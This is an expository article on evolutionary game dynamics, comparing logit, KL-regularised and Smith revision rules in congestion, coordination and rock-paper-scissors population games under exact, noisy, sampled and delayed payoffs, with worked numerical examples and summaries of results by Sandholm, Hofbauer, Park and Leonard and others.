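# Logit, KL-regularised and Smith revision rules in population games with noisy payoffs

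## Population games, revision rules and where payoff errors come from

A population game models strategic interaction among many small, anonymous agents. Each agent chooses one strategy from a common list, and the payoff to each strategy depends on the share of agents choosing each one. Road traffic is the standard example, since how long a trip takes depends on how many other drivers chose the same route. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use the framework, and control engineers use it to design rules by which robots divide tasks among themselves.

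Traditional game theory predicts behaviour by assuming equilibrium, which requires players to understand the game fully and correctly anticipate what everyone else will do. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, points out that this is a strong assumption when there are thousands of players. The alternative is to model how players adjust. Agents occasionally reconsider their choices using a simple revision rule (called a "revision protocol" in the literature), and the analyst works out how the population's behaviour changes over time.

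Many classical results assume that a revising agent observes current payoffs exactly. In practice, observed payoffs may be wrong, delayed or drawn from a small sample, and revision rules differ considerably in how sensitive they are to these errors. Regularised rules, including the logit rule, limit how far payoffs can move an agent's choice from a fixed mix of strategies. Under the Smith rule, which uses no such fixed mix, an agent compares its current strategy with another and switches only if the other has a higher payoff.

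### The game

Suppose many commuters drive from the same suburb to the same town each morning, by either a highway or a back road. A share x₁ of them takes the highway, and the remaining x₂ = 1 − x₁ takes the back road. The pair x = (x₁, x₂) is the population state. With n strategies, the state is a list of n shares that add up to one.

Suppose the highway takes 10 + 10x₁ minutes and the narrower back road takes 10 + 30x₂ minutes. This is an ordinary congestion game with invented numbers. A commuter's payoff is minus the travel time, and the payoff vector p lists the current payoff of every strategy. When the commuters split evenly, the highway takes 15 minutes and the back road 25, so p = (−15, −25).

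A Nash equilibrium is a population state x* at which every strategy in use pays at least as much as every other strategy, so no agent can gain by switching alone. On the two roads, travel times are equal when 10 + 10x₁ = 10 + 30(1 − x₁), which gives x* = (0.75, 0.25) and a trip of 17.5 minutes either way. Payoffs need to be equal only among the strategies in use. If roadworks added 15 minutes to the back road, it would be a Nash equilibrium for everyone to take the highway, with a trip of 20 minutes, because the empty back road would take 25.

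Congestion has a property that makes equilibrium easier to reach: a road gets worse as people move onto it. Contractive games generalise this. Writing F(x) for the payoff vector at state x, a game is contractive if

(y − x) · (F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all states x and y.

The first bracket records which strategies gain users between x and y, and the second records how payoffs change. The condition therefore rules out, roughly, that strategies gaining users also improve relative to those losing them. If a share d of the commuters moves from the back road to the highway, the highway's payoff falls by 10d and the back road's rises by 30d, and the product comes to d(−10d) + (−d)(30d) = −40d². This is negative for every d other than zero, which makes the game strictly contractive, and a strictly contractive game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. (Older papers speak of "stable" games, as Park and Leonard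 (2023) note in *Learning with Delayed Payoffs in Population Games using Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization*.)

Many games fail the test. When people choose between technical standards, for example, each standard becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, so the product is positive and there can be several equilibria. In standard rock-paper-scissors the product is exactly zero, which is the boundary case. Sandholm gives examples of games in which common revision rules cycle forever or behave chaotically. But in contractive games with exact payoffs, the Smith rule leads to the set of Nash equilibria from any starting state, and the logit rule leads to its own, slightly displaced equilibrium.

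### Revision at random times and the mean dynamic

The dynamics assume that agents reconsider only occasionally and that, when they do, they respond to current payoffs without forecasting what others will do next. These assumptions support each other, since acting on current payoffs is most sensible when the population changes slowly.

Each agent has a private alarm clock that rings at random. The times between rings are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1/λ, so the rings form a Poisson process with rate λ, called the revision rate. Because the clocks are independent and run in continuous time, two agents practically never revise at the same instant. When the clock of an agent using strategy i rings, the agent switches to strategy j with probability ρᵢⱼ, which the revision rule specifies.

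The average motion of the population follows by counting. Among N agents, about Nλdt clocks ring in a short time dt. A fraction xᵢ of those rings goes to users of strategy i, and a fraction ρᵢⱼ of these users move to j. That makes N·xᵢ·λ·ρᵢⱼ·dt switches from i to j, each of which changes a share by 1/N. Adding up the arrivals at strategy i and subtracting the departures gives

dxᵢ/dt = λ [ Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ ].

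This differential equation is the mean dynamic. Suppose drivers are evenly split between the highway and the back road, each back-road driver who reconsiders switches with probability 0.2, and no highway driver switches. The highway share initially grows at the rate λ × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1λ, or ten percentage points a week if each driver reconsiders once a week on average.

The equation becomes simpler when the new choice does not depend on the old one. If a revising agent picks strategy i with probability Cᵢ(p) whatever it used before, the sums collapse to

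dxᵢ/dt = λ (Cᵢ(p) − xᵢ),

and the population moves straight towards the current choice probabilities at speed λ. The logit and KL-regularised rules have this form. The Smith rule does not.

A real population has finitely many agents, and its state jumps about in steps of 1/N instead of gliding along a curve. How far can it stray? Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, bounded the largest gap that opens between the two, in any strategy's share, at any moment up to a time T. For one population with n strategies and N large enough, their result reads

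Pr( largest gap up to time T ≥ ε ) ≤ 2(n − 1) exp(−ε²cN).

The probability of failure falls exponentially in the number of agents N. Since N enters through the product ε²N, halving the tolerated gap ε requires four times as many agents for the same guarantee.

The proof shows how the constant c depends on the horizon T. Each revision moves the state by a random step whose average is the mean dynamic's step, so the errors have mean zero and largely cancel over many revisions. Any remaining error also affects later motion, because the population then responds to payoffs at a slightly wrong state. This feedback can magnify an early error by a factor of up to exp(LT), where L measures how sharply the right-hand side of the mean dynamic varies with the state. As a result, c shrinks in proportion to exp(−2LT)/T, so a guarantee over a long horizon may need an enormous population.

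Benaïm and Weibull worked with revisions at fixed intervals of 1/N, then showed that the same argument holds for Poisson clocks. Computer simulations often run in ticks, with several agents revising in the same tick. For these, the textbook chapter *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models* requires a low revision probability per tick, in addition to many agents and a finite time span.

The bound does not cover unlimited time, and no bound of this kind could. If every switch always has some positive probability, as under the logit rule, a finite population eventually visits every possible state, including the one with all the commuters on the back road. This usually takes an extremely long time. Benaïm and Weibull proved that the expected time before the population leaves the neighbourhood of an attractor of the mean dynamic grows at least exponentially with N. Under pure imitation, by contrast,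 nobody can copy an abandoned strategy, so under mild conditions the population eventually settles on a single strategy for good, even if the mean dynamic never goes near such a state.

### The KL-regularised rule and the logit rule

An agent that always chose the best strategy would be a poor model and a fragile design, because its behaviour would change completely whenever two nearly equal top payoffs swapped order. An error of one second in a travel time could then redirect everybody. Regularisation smooths the choice by penalising deviations from a reference distribution θ, a fixed mix in which every strategy has a positive share.

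The charge uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution z lies from another:

D(z‖θ) = Σᵢ zᵢ ln(zᵢ/θᵢ).

The divergence is zero when z equals θ and positive otherwise. For example, if θ = (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is about 0.13 for the mix (0.75, 0.25) and ln 2, about 0.69, for a mix with all the weight on one road.

Park and Leonard define the KL-regularised rule by letting a revising agent draw its strategy from the mix z that maximises

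Σᵢ zᵢpᵢ − η D(z‖θ).

The sum is the average payoff of the mix. The regularisation weight η > 0 scales the penalty for departing from θ. This penalty is in the same units as the payoffs (minutes, for the commuters).

The maximisation has an explicit solution. Attach a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, and set the derivative with respect to each zᵢ to zero:

pᵢ − η ln(zᵢ/θᵢ) − η − μ = 0.

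Solving for zᵢ gives θᵢ exp(pᵢ/η) times a factor that is the same for all strategies, and the requirement of summing to one fixes that factor:

zᵢ = θᵢ exp(pᵢ/η) / Σₖ θₖ exp(pₖ/η).

The solution is unique because the objective is strictly concave. It gives every strategy positive probability because the marginal gain from raising a strategy's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

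Two special cases show what θ does. If all payoffs are equal, the exponentials cancel and z = θ, so an agent with no reason to prefer any strategy falls back on the reference distribution. If θ is uniform, θ itself cancels, and what remains is the logit rule,

zᵢ = exp(pᵢ/η) / Σₖ exp(pₖ/η).

When θ is uniform, the KL divergence is a constant minus the entropy of z. This is why people describe logit choice as maximising average payoff plus an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading one's choices.

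With an even split again, the highway is ten minutes faster. The logit rule picks it with probability 0.73 at η = 10 and 0.88 at η = 5. As η goes to zero, the choice becomes a strict best response, and as η grows, the probability of each road approaches 0.5. A reference distribution that favours the back road, θ = (0.25, 0.75), lowers the highway's probability at η = 10 to 0.48, so the agent would choose the slower road slightly more often. The KL-regularised rule is the logit rule with a fixed term η ln θᵢ added to the payoff of each strategy. A bad θ therefore acts like a permanent payoff error that grows with η.

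### Random shocks as another source of logit choice

The logit formula also has an older justification that does not involve regularisation. Suppose a revising agent adds a random shock to each strategy's payoff and chooses the strategy with the highest total. If the shocks are independent across strategies and follow a Gumbel distribution (also called the extreme-value or double exponential distribution), with each shock below v with probability exp(−exp(−v/η)), then the choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit rule.

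To see why, suppose the total for strategy i comes out at u. The chance that all the rivals fall below u is a product of terms exp(−exp(−(u − pⱼ)/η)), one for each rival j. Multiply this by the probability density of u, substitute w = exp(−u/η), and the integral over all values of u becomes

exp(pᵢ/η) ∫₀^∞ exp(−Sw) dw = exp(pᵢ/η)/S, where S = Σₖ exp(pₖ/η).

The shocks have a standard deviation of about 1.28η. With η = 5 minutes, the logit rule describes commuters who choose the best road after adding a random shock to each road's payoff, where the shocks have a standard deviation of about 6.4 minutes.

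The shocks can represent real differences in taste or circumstance. A commuter who takes the slow road then has a good reason, such as a school on the way. Benaïm and Weibull instead interpret the shocks as noise in observing payoffs, in which case the same commuter has made a mistake. The formula is the same under both interpretations, so η does not necessarily measure how noisy the payoffs are.

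Errors in estimating payoffs are separate from the Gumbel shocks, which are one way to explain the logit rule. Each agent draws new shocks at every revision, and the logit formula already accounts for them. Estimation error is added when an agent applies its revision rule, whichever it is, to an estimate p̂ instead of the true payoffs p. A logit agent then chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(p̂ᵢ/η). The error can have any distribution, last for weeks and affect all agents at once, and its size need not match η. In an engineering application, the designer chooses η, while the sensors and the communication network determine the error.

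### The Smith rule and its rest points

Smith proposed his rule in 1984 to describe how drivers in a highway network adjust their routes. A revising agent using strategy i switches to strategy j with probability

ρᵢⱼ = κ [pⱼ − pᵢ]₊,

where [·]₊ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and κ is a constant small enough to keep the probabilities valid. With κ = 0.02 per minute, a back-road driver who could save ten minutes switches with probability 0.2, and a highway driver stays put. The logit rule with η = 5 produces much more traffic in both directions at the same state: 88 per cent of revising back-road drivers move to the highway, and 12 per cent of revising highway drivers move to the back road, where they lose ten minutes.

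The Smith rule also needs less information than the logit rule. An agent following the Smith rule can pick one alternative at random and compare its payoff with that of the current strategy, whereas logit choice requires the payoffs of all strategies. In a table comparing the main families of rules, Sandholm rates the data requirements as weak for pairwise comparison, which includes the Smith rule, and moderate for perturbed optimisation, which includes the logit rule.

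The rest points of the Smith rule are exactly the Nash equilibria in every population game. Sandholm credits the result to Smith's 1984 paper and to his own 2010 paper, which covers pairwise comparison rules in general. Under the Smith rule, nobody switches at a Nash equilibrium because no strategy has a higher payoff than one in use. Conversely, suppose the mean dynamic is at rest, and consider a strategy with the highest payoff. Nobody leaves it, because no other strategy is better. Since its share is constant, nobody arrives either. But any agent using a worse strategy would switch to it with positive probability, so there are no such agents and the state is a Nash equilibrium.

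The logit rule fails this test. Its mean dynamic is at rest only where each share xᵢ equals the probability of choosing i. At the commuters' Nash equilibrium, both roads take 17.5 minutes, so half of all revising drivers choose each road. Since three quarters of the drivers are on the highway, more leave it than join it. The highway share falls until the highway is faster than the back road by enough to balance the two flows. For η = 5, that happens with about 66 per cent of drivers on the highway, which then takes 16.6 minutes against 20.1 on the back road. For η = 1, the highway share is about 73 per cent, much closer to the Nash share of 75 per cent.

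Such a rest point is a perturbed equilibrium, and for the logit rule a logit equilibrium. Setting zᵢ = xᵢ in the condition for a maximum shows that at a perturbed equilibrium the quantity

pᵢ − η ln(xᵢ/θᵢ)

is the same for all strategies. Payoffs differ there by exactly as much as it takes to hold the population away from θ. It follows that the bias disappears in the lucky case where θ already equals x*, as it does for the logit rule in standard rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibrium is uniform. When the Nash equilibrium leaves some strategy unused, no admissible θ removes the bias completely, because regularised choice gives every strategy a positive probability.

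Smith agents also stop switching at a Nash equilibrium, whereas logit agents at a logit equilibrium keep switching at the full rate. The logit shares stay constant only because arrivals balance departures on average, so in a finite population they still fluctuate. With exact payoffs, the Smith rule therefore seems to have every advantage near equilibrium, and any case for regularisation has to come from payoff errors.

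### Kinds of payoff error

Under all three rules, choices depend only on payoff differences between strategies, so an error matters only if it changes those differences. An error that adds the same amount to every strategy's payoff has no effect. For example, if a traffic service reports every route as three minutes slower than it is, the error doesn't affect which routes drivers choose.

A shared error affects all agents alike, for example because they listen to the same traffic report. If the report understates the back road's time by two minutes, Smith agents settle where the reported times are equal, with 70 per cent on the highway and true times of 17 minutes on the highway and 19 on the back road. If the report errs by a different amount every day, the whole population moves back and forth with the error. Adding agents does not reduce the effect, since they all make the same mistake.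 The bound of Benaïm and Weibull does not limit it either, because the mean dynamic itself moves with the error.

When each agent draws its error independently, the randomness averages out in a large population, but the errors can still change the average switching probabilities. Suppose each revising Smith agent misjudges the difference between the two roads by two minutes, in either direction with equal probability. At the Nash equilibrium, half the revising drivers on each road believe that the other road is quicker, and some of them switch. The highway has three times as many drivers as the back road, so three drivers leave it for every one who joins. With the travel times above, the population settles at about 73 per cent on the highway, compared with 75 per cent at the Nash equilibrium. This bias persists even though the errors have mean zero, because Smith agents respond only to perceived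 gains.

In *Robust Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Finite-Population Games*, Park and Bezerra (2025) consider two ways for a group of robots to estimate payoffs. Either all the robots share one estimate, or each forms its own by exchanging information with its neighbours in a network. In the second case, the errors are somewhere between shared and independent, because neighbours pass the same mistakes on to each other.

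Delay is a different matter. Park and Leonard study payoffs that reflect the population state some time ago, so that p(t) = F(x(t − d)) for a delay d. An authority that needs a week to process its traffic data causes an error of this kind. They also treat a gentler version, in which agents pool their experience. Each revising agent reports the payoff of the strategy it is using, the population updates a running estimate, and for a large population the estimate follows

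dpᵢ/dt = −γ (pᵢ − Fᵢ(x)).

The estimate lags the true payoff by about 1/γ, so γ measures how quickly old reports lose their influence. In either version, the error vanishes once the population stops moving, because old and new payoffs are then the same. Delay alone therefore cannot move a rest point, but it can prevent the population from settling. For example, drivers may keep moving to the highway for a week after it has filled up, and then keep leaving it for too long. Park and Leonard analyse this with passivity, an energy-accounting method from control theory.

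Sampled payoffs arise when an agent judges the situation from a few observations. For example, a commuter at the Nash equilibrium might ask four randomly chosen colleagues how they drove in and treat the answers as representative. There is a 42 per cent chance that exactly three used the highway, which would give the correct estimate. There is a 32 per cent chance that all four did, in which case the commuter concludes that the highway takes 20 minutes and the back road 10, when in fact both take equally long. These errors are independent if agents draw separate samples, but their size depends on the population state, and they take only a few, widely spaced values. They have mean zero here only because travel time rises linearly with traffic. On a road where delay rises steeply near capacity, the estimates would be wrong on average.

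A small population can keep fluctuating even when every agent knows the payoffs exactly. Ten commuters cannot split 75 to 25. With seven on the highway, the highway takes 17 minutes and the back road 19, so a revising Smith driver on the back road has a reason to switch. Once one does, the times are 18 and 16, and the highway drivers have a reason to switch back. A driver who does so gets a 19-minute trip instead of the expected 16, because the rule does not account for the driver's own effect on travel time. This is a finite-population fluctuation rather than a payoff error, but it changes the payoffs agents observe and combines with any errors already in them. Park and Bezerra analyse a model that combines estimated payoffs, a constant delay and a population that can be as small as ten.

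## Logit revision with exact payoffs: a coordination game

In the two-road example, where crowding makes a strategy worse, logit revision moves the equilibrium by a few percentage points. When a strategy improves as more agents use it, the same rule can make an equilibrium disappear, even if every agent knows the payoffs exactly.

Suppose people meet in random pairs, and each uses one of two technical standards, strategy 1 or strategy 2. Each person gets 2 if both use strategy 1, 1 if both use strategy 2, and 0 if they use different strategies. Let x be the share of the population using strategy 1. The expected payoffs are then 2x for strategy 1 and 1 − x for strategy 2, so strategy 1's advantage is 3x − 1.

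The game has three Nash equilibria. The equilibria at x = 0 and x = 1, where everyone uses the same standard, are strict because a lone deviator would get a lower payoff. At x = 1/3 both strategies have a payoff of 2/3, but if a few more agents adopt strategy 1, it becomes the better choice for everyone else.

### The rest points and how two of them vanish

A revising logit agent picks strategy 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(3x − 1)/η)). The mean dynamic is at rest when this probability equals x, or equivalently when

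η ln(x/(1 − x)) = 3x − 1.

The equation has no closed-form solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. The table gives the share of the population playing strategy 1 at each rest point.

| η | near x = 0 | near x = 1/3 | near x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 30.6% | 100.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.75% | 26.5% | 100.0% |
| 0.3 | 6.2% | 18.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.35 | none | none | 99.7% |
| 1 | none | none | 80.4% |
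| 10 | none | none | 51.4% |

At small η, the two outer rest points lie extremely close to the strict equilibria. A deviator from x = 0 loses 1 and a deviator from x = 1 loses 2, so the displacements are roughly exp(−1/η) and exp(−2/η). The middle rest point moves much more, by about 0.23η, away from an even split and towards x = 0. Fewer than half the agents use strategy 1 there, so the logit rule holds the shares constant only if strategy 1 pays less, which in this game requires fewer users than at the mixed equilibrium. The middle point separates the populations that end up near 0 from those that end up near 1, so a larger η shrinks the set of starting states that lead to strategy 2.

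The lower two rest points meet and vanish when the curve of the choice probability against x just touches the diagonal. The curve's slope at a rest point is 3x(1 − x)/η, which must equal 1 where they touch, so η = 3x(1 − x). Substituting this into the rest-point equation gives x ≈ 0.122 and η ≈ 0.321.

When η rises from just below this value to just above it, a population that had settled with 12 per cent on strategy 1 moves to 99.8 per cent. Lowering η again does not return the population to the old equilibrium, because the population is now near x = 1, where a stable rest point exists at every small η.

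The surviving equilibrium has the higher payoffs here, but it can have the lower payoffs in another game with the same logit dynamics. In Stag Hunt, an example in Sandholm's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a hare hunter always gets a payoff of 2, and a stag hunter gets 3 times the share of stag hunters. If x is the share hunting hare, the payoff to hare exceeds the payoff to stag by 2 − 3(1 − x) = 3x − 1. This is the same as strategy 1's advantage in the game above, so the two games have identical logit dynamics. But in Stag Hunt, raising η past 0.321 eliminates the equilibrium in which nearly everyone hunts stag and gets almost 3, and leaves the population getting about 2.

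### Virtual payoffs

At a perturbed equilibrium, payoff differences exactly offset the pull towards the reference distribution. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005), in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, turn this condition into a statement about a modified game. They define the virtual payoff of a strategy as its ordinary payoff minus the marginal cost of giving that strategy more weight. For the logit rule, leaving out a constant, this is

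F̂ᵢ(x) = Fᵢ(x) − η ln xᵢ.

A state is a logit equilibrium exactly when all virtual payoffs are equal. A logit equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game with −η ln xᵢ added to each payoff. At η = 0.2, for example, the 0.75 per cent of agents on strategy 1 earn 0.015 each, and the added term is 0.979. Agents on strategy 2 earn 0.993 each, and the added term is about 0.001, so both virtual payoffs are 0.994.

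The added term rewards rare strategies, and the reward falls as more agents adopt them, as with congestion. In the coordination game, this opposes the benefit of matching. If the share x on strategy 1 rises by a small amount dx, that strategy's advantage in original payoffs rises by 3dx, while its advantage in added terms falls by η dx/(x(1 − x)), which is at least 4η dx. When η exceeds 0.75, the congestion effect is therefore larger at every state, and the modified game is strictly contractive. This condition is sufficient for a single equilibrium but not necessary, since the other two equilibria are already gone at η = 0.321.

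In a game that is contractive to begin with, any positive η has this effect. For two states x and y, now written as full lists of shares,

(y − x)·(F̂(y) − F̂(x)) = (y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) − η Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)(ln yᵢ − ln xᵢ).

The first term on the right is never positive in a contractive game. The sum in the second term is positive whenever x and y differ, because the logarithm is increasing. If x and y were both logit equilibria, each would have equal virtual payoffs across strategies, and the left-hand side would be zero because the changes in shares add up to zero. So a contractive game can have only one logit equilibrium.

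Hofbauer and Sandholm also prove that the population reaches it from every starting state. Let z be the logit choice at the current payoffs. They track the difference between the regularised payoff of z, meaning average payoff minus control cost, and that of the current state x. For the logit rule this gap equals η D(x‖z), so it is zero only when the population already matches its own choice probabilities. Along the mean dynamic, the gap changes at a rate made up of two parts. One part comes from payoffs responding to the movement, and it cannot be positive in a contractive game. The other is

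−λη [D(x‖z) + D(z‖x)].

The gap equals η times the first divergence in the bracket. Over a time t it therefore falls to at most exp(−λt) times its starting value, however small η is. Hofbauer and Sandholm's convergence theorem covers every smooth distribution of payoff shocks with positive density everywhere, not only the one that gives logit choice. For the other distributions, a different control cost replaces the entropy term.

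### Stability at low and high η

Coordination games are not contractive, so analysing them requires other arguments. In *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, Cianfanelli and Como (2023) prove two theorems for all population games with sufficiently smooth payoffs, including games with several populations. Their first example includes the coordination game above, with the strategies relabelled.

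The first theorem establishes that, for every strict Nash equilibrium, there is a threshold for η below which a nearby logit equilibrium exists and is asymptotically stable. As η falls to zero, this logit equilibrium moves continuously to the strict one. This holds because the best strategy near a strict equilibrium earns clearly more than the others, so a small change in the state barely alters the choice probabilities when η is low. The theorem does not apply to the equilibrium at x = 1/3, which is not strict, and the rest point near it is unstable. The result is local, since a game can have several strict equilibria, each with a stable logit equilibrium nearby.

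By the second theorem, the logit equilibrium is unique and globally exponentially stable when η is above some value. The mean dynamic contains a term −λx that pulls any two trajectories together. Payoffs can push them apart only through the choice probabilities, whose sensitivity to the state falls towards zero as η grows. For large enough η, the pull outweighs this effect at every state. As η increases further, the equilibrium tends to an even split across strategies.

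Cianfanelli and Como note that an alternative proof works whenever η exceeds M, the largest factor by which the payoff function magnifies a change in the state. For the coordination game, M is about 1.5 or 1.6, depending on how one measures distance. This condition is sufficient but conservative, since M is roughly five times the η at which the other equilibria vanish.

The linearised equation gives the speed of convergence near a particular rest point. A small deviation u from it follows

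du/dt = −λ [1 − 3x(1 − x)/η] u.

At η = 0.2, deviations from the equilibrium near x = 0 decay at rate 0.89λ, and those from the equilibrium near x = 1 decay at almost exactly λ. Deviations from the middle rest point grow at rate 1.9λ. As η rises, the return to the lower equilibrium slows well before that equilibrium disappears. The decay rate is 0.41λ at η = 0.3 and about 0.1λ at η = 0.32, where a disturbance takes roughly ten times as long to fade as it would without feedback from payoffs. Congestion speeds up the return to equilibrium. For the commuters, whose payoff difference falls by 40 minutes as x goes from 0 to 1, the bracket becomes 1 + 40x(1 − x)/η, and at η = 5 the population returns to its logit equilibrium at a rate of about 2.8λ.

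With more than two strategies, the population can also cycle at intermediate η instead of settling at an equilibrium. Cianfanelli and Como simulate a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a strategy earns 2 against itself, 1 when it wins and −1 when it loses. At η = 0.2 the population settles near one of the three pure strategies, depending on where it starts. At η = 0.5 it approaches a permanent cycle, and at η = 1 it always converges to equal shares. Linearising at equal shares explains the cycle, because that state is stable only for η above 2/3.

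### Where a finite population spends its time

Under the mean dynamic, a population that starts below the middle rest point settles near x = 0 and stays there. A finite population will eventually leave, because logit agents sometimes choose the worse strategy.

Consider N agents revising one at a time. At state x, the next change is an increase with probability proportional to the share on strategy 2 times the probability of choosing strategy 1. A decrease has probability proportional to the share on strategy 1 times the probability of choosing strategy 2. The ratio of the two is

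((1 − x)/x) exp((3x − 1)/η) = exp((F̂₁ − F̂₂)/η).

The difference in virtual payoffs therefore fixes the odds of each step as well as the rest points. In the long run, moves from any state to its neighbour must be as frequent as moves back. Multiplying the odds along the line from 0 to x shows that, for large N, the share of time spent near x is roughly proportional to exp(N·G(x)/η), where

G(x) = x² + (1 − x)²/2 − η [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)].

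The first two terms are the potential of the game, a function whose slope is the payoff difference 3x − 1. The last term is η times the entropy. Sandholm's *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability* gives an exact version for any number of strategies if the game has a potential and agents account for their own effect on the state.

Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that the same function, potential plus weighted entropy, rises along every path of the mean dynamic in a potential game. The function also appears in a different model, from Anderson, Goeree and Holt's *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (2004), in which players adjust a continuous decision, such as a price, in the direction of higher expected payoff, with normally distributed errors. This process settles at a logit equilibrium in every potential game, and η is half the variance of the errors.

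At η = 0.2, G equals 0.501 at the lower equilibrium, 0.456 at the middle rest point and 1.000 at the upper equilibrium. The population therefore spends nearly all its time near x = 1, and the odds in favour of that equilibrium grow like exp(2.5N). Comparing G at x and 1 − x shows that its maximum is above x = 1/2 at every η, so the long-run distribution always favours strategy 1. In Sandholm's computation for Stag Hunt, with 100 agents and η = 0.25, almost all the long-run probability likewise falls on states in which 99 or 100 agents hunt hare.

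Leaving the lower equilibrium means going from 0.501 down to 0.456, against the average direction of movement. The expected wait is of order exp(N(0.501 − 0.456)/0.2), or about exp(0.23N) times the average interval between an agent's revisions, leaving out a factor that grows more slowly with N. If each agent revises once a day, the wait is a couple of centuries for 50 agents and about 20 million years for 100. The exponent contains N because about a quarter of the population must switch before the others switch back, so a larger population needs more unlikely choices. Returning takes on the order of exp(2.7N), which is enormous even for ten agents. For most practical purposes, then, a large population stays near the equilibrium where the mean dynamic first takes it, with slight fluctuations.

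### Small η or large N first

Much of the literature simplifies these calculations by letting η go to zero first. Sandholm and Staudigl (2016), in *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit*, add up the payoff shortfalls of the switches along the escape route with the smallest total. The expected wait is of order exp(total shortfall/η). From x = 0, the first deviator loses about 1, the next about 1 − 3/N, and so on until a third of the agents have moved, for a total of about N/6. The total for escape from x = 1 is about 2N/3. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) obtains the same totals per agent as the areas of triangles between the two payoff lines.

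These payoff losses determine which equilibrium is selected when η is tiny, but an estimate of the waiting time based on them alone can be badly wrong at a moderate η. For 50 agents at η = 0.2, exp(N/(6η)) is about 10¹⁸, whereas the full function G gives about 10⁵. The difference comes from entropy. There are many ways to choose which agents deviate, and at this η that makes escape far easier than the payoff losses alone imply.

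Entropy can also change which equilibrium is selected. Suppose hare pays 2 and stag pays 6.02x², where x is now the share hunting stag. The potential is 0.007 higher when everyone hunts stag than when everyone hunts hare, so stag is selected if η goes to zero before the population size goes to infinity. At η = 0.5, however, entropy adds about 0.009 to the potential at the hare equilibrium and almost nothing at the stag equilibrium. If η stays at 0.5, a sufficiently large population therefore spends most of its time hunting hare.

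This conflict disappears in the limit as η goes to zero and N goes to infinity. *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) proves that in two-strategy games the logit rule selects the same state in the long run whether η goes to zero before N goes to infinity, after it, or at the same time. That state is the pure state with the higher potential, so selection depends on the size of the payoff differences as well as the number of starting states that lead to each equilibrium. For example, when the payoff is 7x² for stag and 2 for hare, more starting states lead to hare, but the logit rule selects stag.

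Whether the limits agree depends on the revision rule. In his lecture notes, Sandholm considers a game in which each strategy does better when it is rare, with a single Nash equilibrium at a share of 2/3. Agents copy successful opponents and occasionally mutate, switching at random at a rate ε. With 100 agents and ε = 0.1, the population spends most of its time fairly near the equilibrium. With ε = 10⁻⁷, it spends 83 per cent of its time with everyone on the same strategy, although any deviator would do better. Imitators cannot revive an abandoned strategy, so the population must wait for a mutation, which is rare when ε is small. Logit agents do not get trapped in this way because, even when η is small, they choose an unused strategy with high probability whenever it pays clearly more.

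## Delayed payoffs: a congestion game and a zero-sum game

With exact payoffs and a small η, the logit rule brings the population close to the Nash equilibrium of any contractive game. Delayed payoffs can prevent this, because a small η also makes agents respond strongly to old information. Park and Leonard study the problem in two games and modify the KL-regularised rule so that η can stay large without moving the final state away from the Nash equilibrium.

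### The two games under the logit rule

In the first game, two populations of commuters each drive from their own origin to their own destination by one of three routes. The outer routes pass through one junction each, and the middle route passes through both junctions and the short road between them. Every road slows down in proportion to its traffic. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the shares of the first population on its three routes, and y₂ is the share of the second population on its own middle route, the travel costs for the first population are

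- route 1: 2.5x₁ + x₂
- route 2: x₁ + 2.5x₂ + x₃ + 0.5y₂
- route 3: x₂ + 2.5x₃

Payoffs are the negatives of these costs, and the second population's costs have the same form. At the only Nash equilibrium, each population splits 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9 across the routes, and every route has cost 11/9. Agents revise at rate λ = 1 and see payoffs one time unit late, so the delay equals the average time between an agent's revisions.

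The second game is a biased rock-paper-scissors between a population of defenders and a population of attackers. Rock wins 1 against scissors, paper wins 0.5 against rock, and scissors wins only 0.1 against paper. The loser loses the same amount. At the only Nash equilibrium, 1/16 of each population plays rock, 10/16 plays paper and 5/16 plays scissors, and every strategy has a payoff of zero. Agents here use the pooled running estimate introduced earlier, with γ = 1.

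When Park and Leonard simulate the logit rule with η = 0.1, both games oscillate. With η = 4.5 in the congestion game and 0.6 in rock-paper-scissors, every trajectory converges, but to a point away from the Nash equilibrium. In the congestion game, solving the logit equilibrium condition gives 34 per cent of drivers on each outer route and 31 per cent on the middle one, which carries 11 per cent at the Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, about 34 per cent play rock, compared with 6 per cent at the Nash equilibrium. An opponent who always plays paper then gains about 0.15 per round, compared with nothing against the Nash mix.

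A short calculation explains the two outcomes on the roads. Suppose route 1 has an excess u of drivers and route 3 has an equal shortage. Near the logit equilibrium, this imbalance follows

du/dt = −u(t) − k·u(t − 1), with k = 2.5a/η,

where a is the equilibrium share of route 1. The first term arises because revising agents choose afresh whatever they did before, which always shrinks the imbalance. The second term is their response to late payoffs. If it is strong, drivers keep leaving route 1 after the excess has gone. With a delay of one unit, oscillations grow when k exceeds 2.26. When k is below 1, the imbalance dies out however long the delay is.

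At η = 0.1, k is about 10.6, and at η = 4.5 it is about 0.19. The dynamics switch from oscillating to settling as η rises past about 0.43. In rock-paper-scissors the threshold is about 0.11, so η = 0.1 is only just small enough to cause oscillation.

In a related model where the game itself responds to the population after a delay, *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) likewise finds that oscillations start when this delay reaches a critical value.

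### Passivity as energy bookkeeping

The calculation above covers only small deviations from one rest point. Passivity can guarantee convergence from every starting state. The idea comes from physical systems such as electrical circuits, which eventually come to rest if no component generates energy and some dissipate it.

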